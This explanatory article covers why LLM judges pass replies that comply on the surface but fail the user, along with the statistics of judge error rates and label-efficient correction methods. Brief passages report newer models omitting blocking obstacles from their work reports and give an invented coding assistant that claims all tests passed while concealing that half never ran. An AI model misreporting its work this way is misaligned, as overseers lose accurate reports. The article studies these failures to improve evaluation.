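# Why language-model judges miss replies that follow the instructions but fail the user

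## How a language model grades a dialogue, and what it means for a reply to comply but fail

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce new text in response to the text it receives. Chatbots, customer-service assistants and coding agents run on LLMs. Their developers want to know how good the replies are, but people can read only a small share of them. Many developers therefore use another LLM to grade the replies. The grading model is called the LLM judge, and the model it grades is called the candidate model.

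A compliant-looking failure is a reply that superficially meets the stated requirements but does not do what the user meant or serve the purpose behind a requirement. Several kinds of experiment have found that judges pass such replies, an error that is hard to notice. To fix it, a developer needs to know whether the judge cannot recognise the failure or whether the problem lies in the criteria, the context the judge receives, or what happens to its verdict afterwards.

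### The grading procedure

The developer begins with a prompt, the text given to the judge, which usually opens with an instruction. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) instructed their judge to be impartial, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to write a short explanation before giving a rating from 1 to 10. They also specified the exact format of the rating so that a program could find it.

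The conversation comes next, and a developer can include only the last reply or everything back to the first message. When Zheng and colleagues split two-turn conversations across two prompts, the judge struggled to locate the assistant's earlier answer. In one case OpenAI's GPT-4, their main judge, gave a wrong verdict because it referred to the wrong text. Putting the complete conversation into one prompt greatly reduced the problem.

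The rubric is the list of criteria the judge scores. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, gave their judges a rubric of four items for whole dialogues: fluency, coherence and commonsense, each scored 0 or 1, and overall quality, scored from 1 to 5. The prompt defined each item and gave examples of faults. For instance, a dialogue is incoherent if a speaker is flying to London for the first time and later mentions having been there before. They argued that some of the field's usual criteria were outdated. Their three annotators read 100 dialogues generated by the model GPT-3.5 and found no fluency problems. A judge using a rubric can thus give full marks for qualities that nearly every reply now has.

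If a good answer already exists, the developer can add it to the judge's prompt as a reference answer. This works better for arithmetic than for conversation, where many different replies would be acceptable.

The judge then generates its verdict. Following an earlier survey, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe the whole procedure as a function in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. The function takes the mode of grading, the criteria, the item to grade and an optional reference. It returns a score, label or ranking, and can also return an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

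The effect of a judge's errors depends on how developers use its verdicts. When they rank models by average score, the ranking may still be right even if the judge is too lenient, provided it is equally lenient towards all of them. When they release a new version only if enough of its replies pass, a wrong pass can let a faulty version reach users. Developers can also use the scores to train the candidate model to produce more of whatever scored well, in which case any kind of failure that the judge rewards will become more common.

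### Grading one reply or comparing two

In single-answer grading, the judge scores one reply by itself. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two replies to the same request or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows quickly as models are added, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. They add that single-answer grading takes fewer judgments but can miss small differences between replies, and that its scores are likely to shift more when the developer changes the judge model.

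A pairwise verdict can be right even when both replies are bad, so it can favor a reply that looks compliant but fails the user. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which a user asked how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases would affect daily life, and wanted three examples. LLaMA-13B repeated itself about the money supply. Vicuna-13B gave three tidy examples, but in the first, mortgage and car-loan rates went up, whereas bond purchases ordinarily push rates down. GPT-4 reasonably preferred Vicuna's reply, but it also described that reply as "relevant and accurate" despite the error.

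LLM judges became respectable because of a result from pairwise comparison. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. They compared GPT-4's preferences with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom they treated as experts. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement fell to 66%, compared with 63% to 67% between experts, depending on the turn. GPT-4's agreement with the experts also rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality.

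Those figures measure how often the judge and a person favoured the same reply. They don't measure how many bad replies a judge would pass if it graded each one alone. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged a related limit in their measure, which combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single preference.

Chehbouni and colleagues borrow the distinction between reliability and validity from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects the concept it is supposed to measure. A judge that passes the same useless reply ten times out of ten is reliable, but its verdict on that reply is invalid. Validity depends partly on whether the measure covers all the relevant aspects of the concept. If a developer thinks of a good reply as one that solves the user's problem, but the rubric lists only tone, accuracy and policy,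 the rubric omits the most important aspect.

### What the words say and what the speaker means

Users rarely spell out everything they want. Pragmatics is the study of how people convey more than their literal words. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, quotes the linguist Gerald Gazdar's rough formula for it: meaning minus truth conditions, or whatever an utterance means beyond what would make the sentence true.

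Much of the field goes back to the philosopher H. P. Grice, who presented his ideas in lectures at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that people in a conversation normally share a purpose, however loose, and expect one another to contribute what is needed for it at each stage. He called this expectation the cooperative principle and sorted the more specific expectations under it into four groups of maxims, each with a practical analogy.

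Quantity means saying as much as the purpose requires and no more. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Quality means that speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for, just as a cook who needs sugar does not expect salt. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant". A person mixing a cake has no use for a good book, or even for an oven cloth, though the cloth might be welcome later. Manner covers clarity, brevity and order.

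Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, so they can work out things the speaker has not said, which Grice called implicatures. In his example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and hears that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener looks for a reason to mention prison and may conclude that the friend is the sort of person to be tempted by the money, though the speaker didn't say so. Everyday requests work in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Paul Grice* gives the example "Could you close the door?", which has the form of a question about ability but which people answer by closing the door.

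Implicature also explains how a true reply can mislead. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives Grice's example of a driver who is low on gas and a passer-by who mentions a station around the corner. The driver will assume the station is open. If the passer-by knows it has closed down, the reply is true but still leaves the driver without fuel. Grice called quietly breaching a maxim in this way "violating" it, and noted that it is liable to mislead. He contrasted it with opting out, where the speaker openly refuses to cooperate, for example by saying "my lips are sealed." An assistant that openly declines a request has opted out, so the user knows to look elsewhere.

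A presupposition is something an utterance takes for granted. "The king of France is bald" and "The king of France is not bald" both take for granted that France has a king. Answering yes or no to "Is the king of France bald?" therefore leaves that assumption uncorrected, and a helpful reply has to correct it separately.

Gvoždiak objects that theories in Grice's tradition rest on assumptions about human speakers that fit predictive systems poorly. This objection is stronger when the question is whether a chatbot has intentions than when it is how to grade replies, because the person who wrote the request does have intentions and will interpret the reply as people normally do. A harder problem, which Grice himself found exceedingly difficult, is to say what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift during a conversation. A developer who writes "relevant" into a rubric leaves that problem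 to the judge.

### Three questions about one reply

A grader can separately check whether a reply meets the stated constraints, such as length, tone, format and company policy, whether its literal content is true, and whether it serves the purpose of the request. A reply may solve the user's problem despite running ten words over its limit. It may also fail to solve the problem even though it meets every constraint and says nothing false.

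In an invented example, a traveller asks an airline's assistant for help because the app won't let them check in and their flight leaves in two hours. The booking record, which the assistant can consult, shows that the traveller can't check in until staff at the airport desk inspect their passport. The desk closes one hour before departure. The assistant apologises, explains that online check-in opens 24 hours before a flight, adds that installing the latest version of the app fixes many check-in errors, and wishes the traveller a pleasant journey. Both statements are true, and the airline's policy permits everything in the reply.

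Now suppose the judge has a rubric of four items, worth a point each:

- The reply is polite.
- Its statements are accurate.
- It stays within the airline's policy.
- It addresses the topic the user raised.

The reply scores 4 out of 4, and no item is a mistake, but it fails the purpose of the request. The traveller wanted to be on the flight, is still not checked in, and may now spend part of the one useful hour updating an app that cannot solve the problem. One sentence telling them to go to the desk at once, and when it closes, would have helped more than the whole reply. In Grice's terms, the assistant gave too little of the information that the purpose required, and the advice about the app was like the oven cloth in his example, suitable at some other moment.

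Developers have reasons for leaving the user's purpose out of rubrics, since it is harder to grade than politeness. A judge that receives the conversation without the booking record has no evidence that updating the app is useless. People may also disagree about what a user wanted, and there are some purposes an assistant should not serve. An assistant can sometimes serve the user's purpose without completing the task. If the assistant had explained that it could not check the traveller in but the desk could, the traveller would have had what they needed.

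### How replies comply and still fail

Compliant-looking failures take several recurring forms, which can overlap. The examples are invented.

- Over-literal answer: a user asks whether the assistant could move a meeting to Friday, and it replies that it could, leaving the meeting where it was.
- Evasion: a user asks whether a particular medicine is safe with alcohol, and the reply is a paragraph on the importance of reading labels.
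- Omission of the decisive fact: a coding assistant reports that every test it ran has passed, without mentioning that a missing file kept half of the tests from running.
- Accepted false presupposition: a user asks how long the refund on a non-refundable ticket will take, and the reply is that refunds normally take ten days.
- An action that resembles the required one: a rule requires the assistant to confirm a caller's identity before changing an order, so it asks for a name and accepts whatever name it gets.
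- A reply that ignores an earlier turn: a user mentions a nut allergy in the first message, and six messages later the assistant recommends an almond cake.

The almond cake is a cross-turn failure, which a grader can detect only by comparing several turns of the conversation. Someone who read only the recommendation would find a good recipe.

Omissions pose a different problem for a judge, because a reply can leave out something important even when every sentence in it is true. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the company's new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Citing OpenAI's safety documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models nevertheless performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether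 a model behaves as its developers intend. A judge that receives only such a model's final report, without a record of the work, has little evidence that anything was left out.

### Measuring a judge's errors

To measure how often a judge misses failures, researchers need ground truth, meaning a label they treat as correct for each reply. The labels come from human review or from the way researchers built the test, for instance by planting a known fault in a good dialogue. These labels can be wrong. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that studies collect human judgments under vague and inconsistent definitions, so a judge that matches those judgments may be matching something other than quality.

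As an invented example, suppose a judge grades 1,000 replies one at a time, and 900 are good and 100 are bad according to the ground truth.

| Ground truth | Judge flags as bad | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad replies | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Good replies | 27 | 873 | 900 |
| Total | 47 | 953 | 1,000 |

Agreement is the share of replies on which the judge and the ground truth give the same verdict. The judge flagged 20 bad replies and passed 873 good ones, so agreement is 893 out of 1,000, or 89.3%. Failure recall is the share of bad replies that the judge flags, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of good replies that it flags, here 27 out of 900, or 3%.

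Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. The judge flags 4.7% of all replies, and 10% are bad. If its flags fell at random, judge and ground truth would both count a reply as bad in 0.047 × 0.10 = 0.0047 of cases, and both count it as good in 0.953 × 0.90 = 0.8577. Chance alone would therefore produce agreement of 0.8624. Kappa divides the judge's gain over chance by the largest gain possible:

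κ = (0.893 − 0.8624) / (1 − 0.8624) ≈ 0.22

This judge agrees with the ground truth on almost nine replies in ten, but its kappa is much closer to 0 (chance level) than to 1 (perfect agreement).

These measures require a separate verdict on each reply. When the judge instead compares two replies, one of which is known to be better, researchers usually report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the better reply. If ties are not allowed, random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

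## What a judge's error rates imply

The invented judge that graded 1,000 replies agreed with the ground truth on 89.3% of them, yet missed four failures in five. From such error rates a developer can calculate how far the judge's score is from the truth, whether discarding the replies it flags is worthwhile, and how much human labelling it can replace. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, describe a judge and a candidate with three numbers:

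- b is the candidate's true pass rate, the share of its replies that are good.
- p is the chance that the judge passes a good reply, or one minus the false alarm rate.
- q is the chance that the judge flags a bad reply, which is its failure recall.

For the invented judge, b = 0.9, p = 0.97 and q = 0.2. The arithmetic is the same whatever causes the errors.

### The judge's score

A judge's score for a candidate is the share of replies it passes. Bad replies that get through raise the score by (1 − q)(1 − b), and good replies that the judge flags lower it by (1 − p)b. Dorner and colleagues call the difference judge bias:

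judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

In the example, the difference between the measured and true pass rates is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.053. The judge's pass rate is 95.3% when the true rate is 90%, so the candidate appears to fail less than half as often as it does. Grading more replies doesn't help, because the score converges to 95.3%.

The size of the bias depends on the candidate's true pass rate, b. Rearranging the terms gives the judge's pass rate as (1 − q) + (p + q − 1)b, which for this judge is 0.8 + 0.17b. If the developer improves the candidate from a true pass rate of 80% to 90%, halving its failures, the reported rate rises only from 93.6% to 95.3%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overrates weak candidates and underrates strong ones. By their formula, this judge overrates every candidate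 whose true pass rate is below about 96.4%.

A developer might instead use the verdicts as a filter and send users only the replies that pass. The filter would remove 20 bad replies and 27 good ones. Of the 953 replies that pass, 80 are bad, so 8.4% of the replies users receive would still fail them, compared with 10% without a filter.

### Agreement and rankings

A judge's agreement rate doesn't distinguish between passing bad replies and flagging good ones. If a judge agrees with the ground truth on a share r of replies and all its errors are of one kind, the pass rate it gives is off by 1 − r. For a candidate with a true pass rate of 90%, a judge that passes every reply has 90% agreement and gives a pass rate of 100%. A judge that flags all the bad replies and an equal number of good ones also has 90% agreement, but it gives a pass rate of 80%.

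Dorner and colleagues prove the general version as their Proposition 2. For any agreement r of at least b, some combination of p and q biases the score upward by the full 1 − r, and for any r of at least 1 − b, some combination biases it downward by the same amount. In the worst case, the judge overrates one candidate and underrates another by 1 − r each, so it is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points at 90% agreement. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, so agreement alone would have to exceed 99% to guarantee their order.

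Real judges may do better or worse than their agreement suggests, depending on which errors they make. Dorner and colleagues showed this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by scoring models against a judge's answers instead of the correct ones. Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate as a judge, ranked the ten leading models of mid-2024 badly out of order. An artificial judge with only 60% accuracy but random errors ranked them in almost the same order as the correct answers did. Random errors affect every candidate about equally, whereas a real model's errors tend to coincide with those of other models.

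Their Proposition 1 covers the extreme case of that overlap. Suppose a judge answers a set of yes-or-no questions and marks each candidate's answers by whether they match its own, and every candidate is right wherever the judge is right and on some other questions too. The judge then ranks the candidates in exactly the reverse of their true order.

When the judge is right, every candidate is also right and gets the mark. When the judge is wrong, only candidates that are also wrong get the mark, because there is only one possible wrong answer. A candidate's score is therefore the judge's accuracy plus the candidate's own error rate. If the judge is right 80% of the time, a candidate with 85% accuracy scores 80 + 15 = 95%, and one with 95% accuracy scores 80 + 5 = 85%.

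A dialogue judge can recognise a reply as better than the one it would have written, so it doesn't have to follow this procedure. The result applies to the extent that the judge fails to recognise better replies. If it reads a request too literally and marks replies against that reading, it will score a reply that makes the same mistake above one that does what the user meant.

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, studied what a developer can learn from a judge without any human labels. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the developer can recover the true ranking if p and q are the same for every candidate and the judge does better than chance, because the reported pass rate then rises linearly with the true one. Many combinations of b, p and q produce the same verdicts, so the developer can't recover the true scores. On scales with three or more levels, such as 1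 to 5, even the ranking can be impossible to determine without further assumptions, however many replies the judge grades.

### Correcting the score with human labels

Some human labels are therefore necessary, but a judge may reduce how many. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the judge grades a large set of replies, and both people and the judge grade a small random sample. The developer estimates the judge's bias from the difference between the human and judge pass rates on the sample, then uses that estimate to correct the judge's pass rate on the large set.

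Suppose the judge passes 95.0% of 100,000 replies. In a random sample of 1,000 more replies, the judge passes 95.3% and people pass 90.0%. The corrected estimate of the pass rate is 95.0 + (90.0 − 95.3) = 89.7%.

This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions. It may still be imprecise, which is measured by its variance, or how widely it would scatter from one sample to another. With n human labels and no judge, the variance is b(1 − b)/n, or 0.090/n in the example. With PPI and an almost unlimited supply of verdicts, it is the variance of the difference between the human and judge labels, divided by n. The judge is too generous on 8% of replies and too harsh on 2.7%, which gives (0.107 − 0.053²)/n, or 0.104/n, so the developer would have got a more precise estimate from the human labels alone.

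A weight on the judge's contribution fixes this. Let s be the human label (1 for good, 0 for bad) and s̃ the judge's verdict (1 for pass, 0 for flag). The tuned estimate is

mean of s in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate in the large set − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. When the large set is very large, the variance is

[Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, s̃) + λ² Var(s̃)] / n

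The variance of the estimate is smallest when λ = Cov(s, s̃)/Var(s̃). It then equals Var(s)(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the human labels s and the judge's verdicts s̃. So n human labels plus the judge give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone.

In the example, the covariance is 0.873 − 0.9 × 0.953 = 0.0153, the variance of the human labels is 0.09 and the variance of the verdicts is 0.953 × 0.047 = 0.0448. Hence

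ρ² = 0.0153² / (0.09 × 0.0448) ≈ 0.058

and 1/(1 − ρ²) is about 1.06. A thousand human labels with the judge's help are worth about 1,060 without it, a saving of roughly 6%.

### The twofold limit

A better statistical method cannot raise that figure. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that uses only pass-or-fail labels and verdicts has a lower variance than tuned PPI. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result on how much information a sample contains about an unknown quantity.

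By the paper's Theorem 6, ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement is at least 50% and no higher than the candidate's true pass rate. Since 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, the judge can then at most double the value of the human labels, no matter how many replies it grades (Corollary 7).

Suppose the candidate fails on 100 of 1,000 replies and the judge also makes 100 errors, so that the pass rate and agreement are both 90%. The most useful judge with this many errors catches all 100 failures and makes all its errors on good replies. Every reply it passes is good, but so are half of the 200 it flags. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each human label used with the judge is worth 1.8 labels used alone. As candidate and judge both approach perfection, this figure rises towards the limit of 2.

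The invented judge also meets the condition, since its 89.3% agreement is just below the candidate's 90%, but it falls far short of doubling the effective number of labels because it makes most of its errors on bad replies. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any judge better than chance, ρ² cannot exceed the smaller of p and q, so a judge that misses most compliant-looking failures cannot save much labelling. With a failure recall of 20%, each human label can be worth at most 1.25 labels, even if the judge never raises a false alarm.

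Lack of bias does not help by itself either. A judge that passed a random 90% of replies would report exactly the right score for this candidate and agree with the ground truth 82% of the time. Its verdicts would contain no information about which replies were good, so ρ² would be zero. The developer would still need as many human labels as before to know that the score was right.

Dorner and colleagues measured ρ on existing benchmarks with models available in 2024. On MMLU, the best possible gain was below twofold, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4's verdicts had agreed closely with those of human experts, it was below twofold for all six candidates. Replacing the judge's yes-or-no verdict with its probability for each answer raised the gain somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain then slightly exceeded twofold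 for one moderately weaker model but remained below twofold for stronger or similar ones.

### When judging is easier than the task

The theorem compares the judge's agreement with the candidate's pass rate. Reading it as a limit on judging newer models with older ones requires assuming that judging a reply is about as hard as producing it. Under that assumption, a judge less capable than the candidate makes at least as many mistakes in grading as the candidate makes in replying.

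Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for tasks where checking is much easier than doing, and for tasks with enough data to train a specialised grader. They also extend the limit to better judges. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the candidate, the gain is at most 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the candidate could therefore make each human label worth up to four.

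In dialogue, judging a reply can be easier or harder than writing it. It is easier when the developer gives the judge a reference answer saying that the traveller must go to the airport desk, and harder when the judge lacks the booking record that the assistant could consult. Changing the judge's prompt could therefore raise q and so increase the possible saving, but applying a better formula to the same verdicts could not.

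The limit is also easier to avoid when the candidate is weak. A judge must agree with the ground truth more than 60% of the time for a candidate that fails on 40% of replies, but more than 99% of the time for one that fails on 1%. Even then, a larger saving is possible but not assured.

### Working backwards from the error rates

A developer who already knows p and q can solve for b directly. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges:

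b = (judge's pass rate − (1 − q)) / (p + q − 1)

With the example's numbers, this is (0.953 − 0.8)/0.17 = 0.9, which recovers the true failure rate of 10%.

Small errors in p change the estimate a lot because the denominator is small. Suppose the true p is 0.97. If the developer estimates it as 0.96, the formula gives 0.153/0.16 = 0.956, a failure rate of 4.4%. If the developer estimates it as 0.98, the failure rate comes out at 15%, more than three times as high. An error of one point in q matters much less. Using 0.21 instead of 0.20 gives a failure rate of 9.4%.

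A judge may flag nothing, as happened with a check on one deployed ordering agent. Then p = 1 and q = 0, the judge passes every reply, and the formula becomes 0/0, so the verdicts are consistent with any failure rate from 0 to 100%. The same is true of any judge with p + q = 1, because it flags good and bad replies equally often.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than a direct estimate from the same number of human labels. If verdicts are unlimited and p and q are equal, both must exceed about 85% for a candidate with a true pass rate of 50%, and about 93% for a candidate at 90%. They tested seven judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two anonymous models, and none met the condition. The stronger judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it, so the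 same method can be worthwhile on easier comparisons.

### How many failures it takes to measure recall

The developer must estimate q from failures that people have found, and these are scarce when the candidate is good. For a proportion near 20%, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error of 10 points gives

1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.1² ≈ 61.5

or 62 known failures. If the candidate fails on 10% of replies, people have to label about 620 random replies to find that many. The result would still be vague, since it would only place the judge's failure recall between roughly 10% and 30%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 246 failures, or 2,460 replies. For a candidate that fails on 1% of replies, even the 10-point margin takes about 6,200.

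Reviewing only the flagged replies takes less work but can't measure recall, because the failures the judge missed are all among the replies it passed. In the example, 80 of the 953 passed replies are failures, and people have to read passed replies to find them. Planting faults makes that search unnecessary, but recall measured on planted faults applies to real use only if the judge catches planted and natural failures equally often.

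### Newer estimators and their assumptions

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these corrections with two others. The first, maximum likelihood, chooses the values of b, p and q that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable. The second is based on the efficient influence function. For pass-or-fail verdicts, it estimates from the human-labelled sample what share of passed replies and what share of flagged replies are good, then applies those shares to everything the judge graded.

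In the example, 91.6% of the replies the judge passes are good, compared with 57.4% of those it flags. The judge helps so little because most of the replies it flags are good, and it flags only about 5% of all replies.

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples both methods have the same variance as tuned PPI, that plain PPI has a higher variance, and that the Rogan–Gladen correction has the highest. The table applies their formulas to the example, assuming unlimited judge verdicts.

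| Method | Variance × number of human labels | Labels needed to match 1,000 used alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 0.090 | 1,000 |
| Plain PPI | 0.104 | about 1,160 |
| Tuned PPI, maximum likelihood or efficient influence function | 0.085 | about 940 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.46 | about 16,200 |

The ordering also held on real data. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge Chatbot Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, and used human labels for a tenth of them. The 90% confidence intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for the three best methods and 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen, which is nearly the whole range of possible win rates. Intervals from the raw verdicts were narrow, but for some pairings they never contained the true win rate.

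All the methods in the table except Rogan–Gladen need the human-labelled replies to be a random sample of the replies under evaluation. This requirement is easy to violate, since a developer who wants to measure recall may fill the labelled set with known failures until they make up half of it. The judge's bias in that set is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.385, and plain PPI would subtract it from 95.3% and report a pass rate of 56.8%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 90%, because it needs only p and q to be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues favour it for this reason. With a judge as weak as the one in the example, however, drawing a random sample takes far less effort than making up for Rogan–Gladen's extra variance.

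The assumption that p and q stay the same can fail when the developer changes the candidate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge and one set of error rates for both models, Rogan–Gladen put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma, with p + q − 1 at about 0.38 and 0.09 respectively. Tuned PPI with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points.

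A new version of a candidate may fail in less obvious ways than the old one, such as by following the instructions but failing the user. If so, q falls, and error rates measured on the old version make the new one look better than it is. Fiedler recommends measuring p and q for each candidate and reporting them with confidence intervals, but warns that good values don't guarantee a correct comparison. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equal and the judge's quality did not differ clearly between them, yet the shared correction produced a difference that wasn't there.

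*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that developers can use to decide whether to release a candidate. The test certifies the candidate only if there is strong evidence that its failure rate is below a chosen limit. It converts that limit into the rate at which the judge would flag replies. With the example's judge, a failure rate of 10% corresponds to flags on 0.03 + 0.17 × 0.10 = 4.7% of replies, and a failure rate of 5% to flags on 3.85%. The flag rates of an acceptable and an unacceptable candidate might therefore differ by less than one percentage point. To allow for uncertainty in p and q, the test lowers the threshold further, and lowers it more when there are few human labels.

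Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which this test is more likely to certify a good candidate than a test on the human labels alone. The square of (p + q − 1) must exceed a quantity that depends on the error rates, the limit and the true failure rate. For the example's judge, a 10% limit and a candidate that really fails 5% of the time, the square is 0.029 and the quantity is about 1.2, so the developer should use the human labels alone. The test assumes that both sets of replies are independent random samples from the same source. It also relies on an approximation that Feng and colleagues say may become inaccurate when failures are rare or the labelled set is tiny. They found that an ideal version with exactly known error rates performed much better than their test, which suggests that much of the test's weakness comes from having to estimate the judge's error rates.

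*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) adds limits to maximum likelihood to make the estimate steadier when human labels are few. It uses those labels to calculate plausible ranges for the judge's failure recall and false alarm rate, and allows only values inside those ranges. The estimate can be biased if the true rates lie outside them, so Dorner and colleagues' proof about unbiased methods does not cover it.

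The gains were modest. On tests of toxic-comment classification and unsafe replies, the average squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with the best earlier methods that treated all replies alike. It fell by up to about 30% when Shen and colleagues also grouped replies by the judge's confidence and estimated separate error rates for each group. That version depends on the judge being less confident where it is more often wrong, or at least on its errors differing between the groups. Shen and colleagues also show that when failures are rare, an error in the false alarm rate biases the estimate most. At a 10% failure rate, a small error in that rate biases the estimate nine times as much as an equal error in failure recall.

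## Tests on questions the judge cannot answer itself

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compared how well judges graded answers to questions they could and could not answer themselves. Without a correct reference answer, judges agreed closely with experts only on questions the judges had answered correctly themselves.

### Five kinds of reference

Finance professionals wrote 80 two-turn conversations containing 160 questions, with a worked answer to each. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. They first checked GPT-4's reference answers to those questions, found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40, and rewrote them.

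Six models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. Three people graded each reply with the reference answer in front of them, and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% of cases in which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges, both of single replies and of pairs in which exactly one reply was correct. The judge's prompt contained one of the following:

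- no reference answer
- the judge's own answer to the question
- a correct answer written by a person
- a version of that answer which a person had edited to make it wrong
- an answer to some other question, picked at random.

The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judges and the human graders on pairs of replies. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the judge's own attempt at the question.

| Judge | Right, no reference | Right, own answer | Right, human answer | Wrong, no reference | Wrong, own answer | Wrong, human answer |
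|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When GPT-4o judged replies with its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the rest. With a human answer as the reference, its kappa on the second group rose to 0.83. When it judged single replies, its kappa on questions it had got wrong was similarly 0.13 with its own answer and 0.81 with a human one. These single-reply figures are less certain because there were few such questions.

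A correct reference also let a weak judge beat a much stronger one. On single replies overall, Qwen 2.5 7B with human reference answers had a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without them. A reference leaves the judge less to work out. For example, one finance question asks how a two-year lease of telephones affects a business's accounts for 2023. The lease starts in April 2023, and the business pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The accounting standard lets a business spread the cost of leasing low-value items evenly, so the expense for 2023 is nine months' worth of $10,500 a year, or $7,875. A judge without a reference has to know this rule and do the sum, while a judge with one mainly has to notice that a reply giving $3,000, the amount paid that year, doesn't match.

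Earlier studies had similar results. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues tested thirteen judges and found that only the largest and best agreed reasonably well with people. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) found that a model that had answered a question wrongly could still grade answers to it accurately if given the reference answer.

A model can also write the reference answers. On the questions GPT-4o answered correctly, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.46 without references, 0.61 when they were given GPT-4o's answers as references, and 0.69 when they were given human ones. People had confirmed that those GPT-4o answers were correct, so developers can skip writing references but still need to check them. Krumdick and colleagues also warn that a judge that uses its own answers as references becomes more biased towards its own replies.

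### How an average hides the problem

GPT-4o correctly answered 68% of the finance questions and 75% of the others. Most of its verdicts were therefore on questions it could answer, so its average mainly reflects those verdicts.

Pooling the two groups can also produce a kappa higher than either group's. When judging single replies without references, Yi 1.5 34B had an overall kappa of 0.38, but only 0.23 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.18 on the rest. This can happen when a judge can tell easy questions from hard ones.

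Suppose 90 of 100 replies to easy questions are good, but only 10 of 100 replies to hard questions are. A judge that reads none of the replies passes 90 of the first set and 10 of the second, chosen at random. Within each set, it agrees with the correct verdicts 82% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Across both sets, agreement is still 82%, but half the replies are good and the judge passes half, so the rate expected by chance is only 50% and kappa rises to (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

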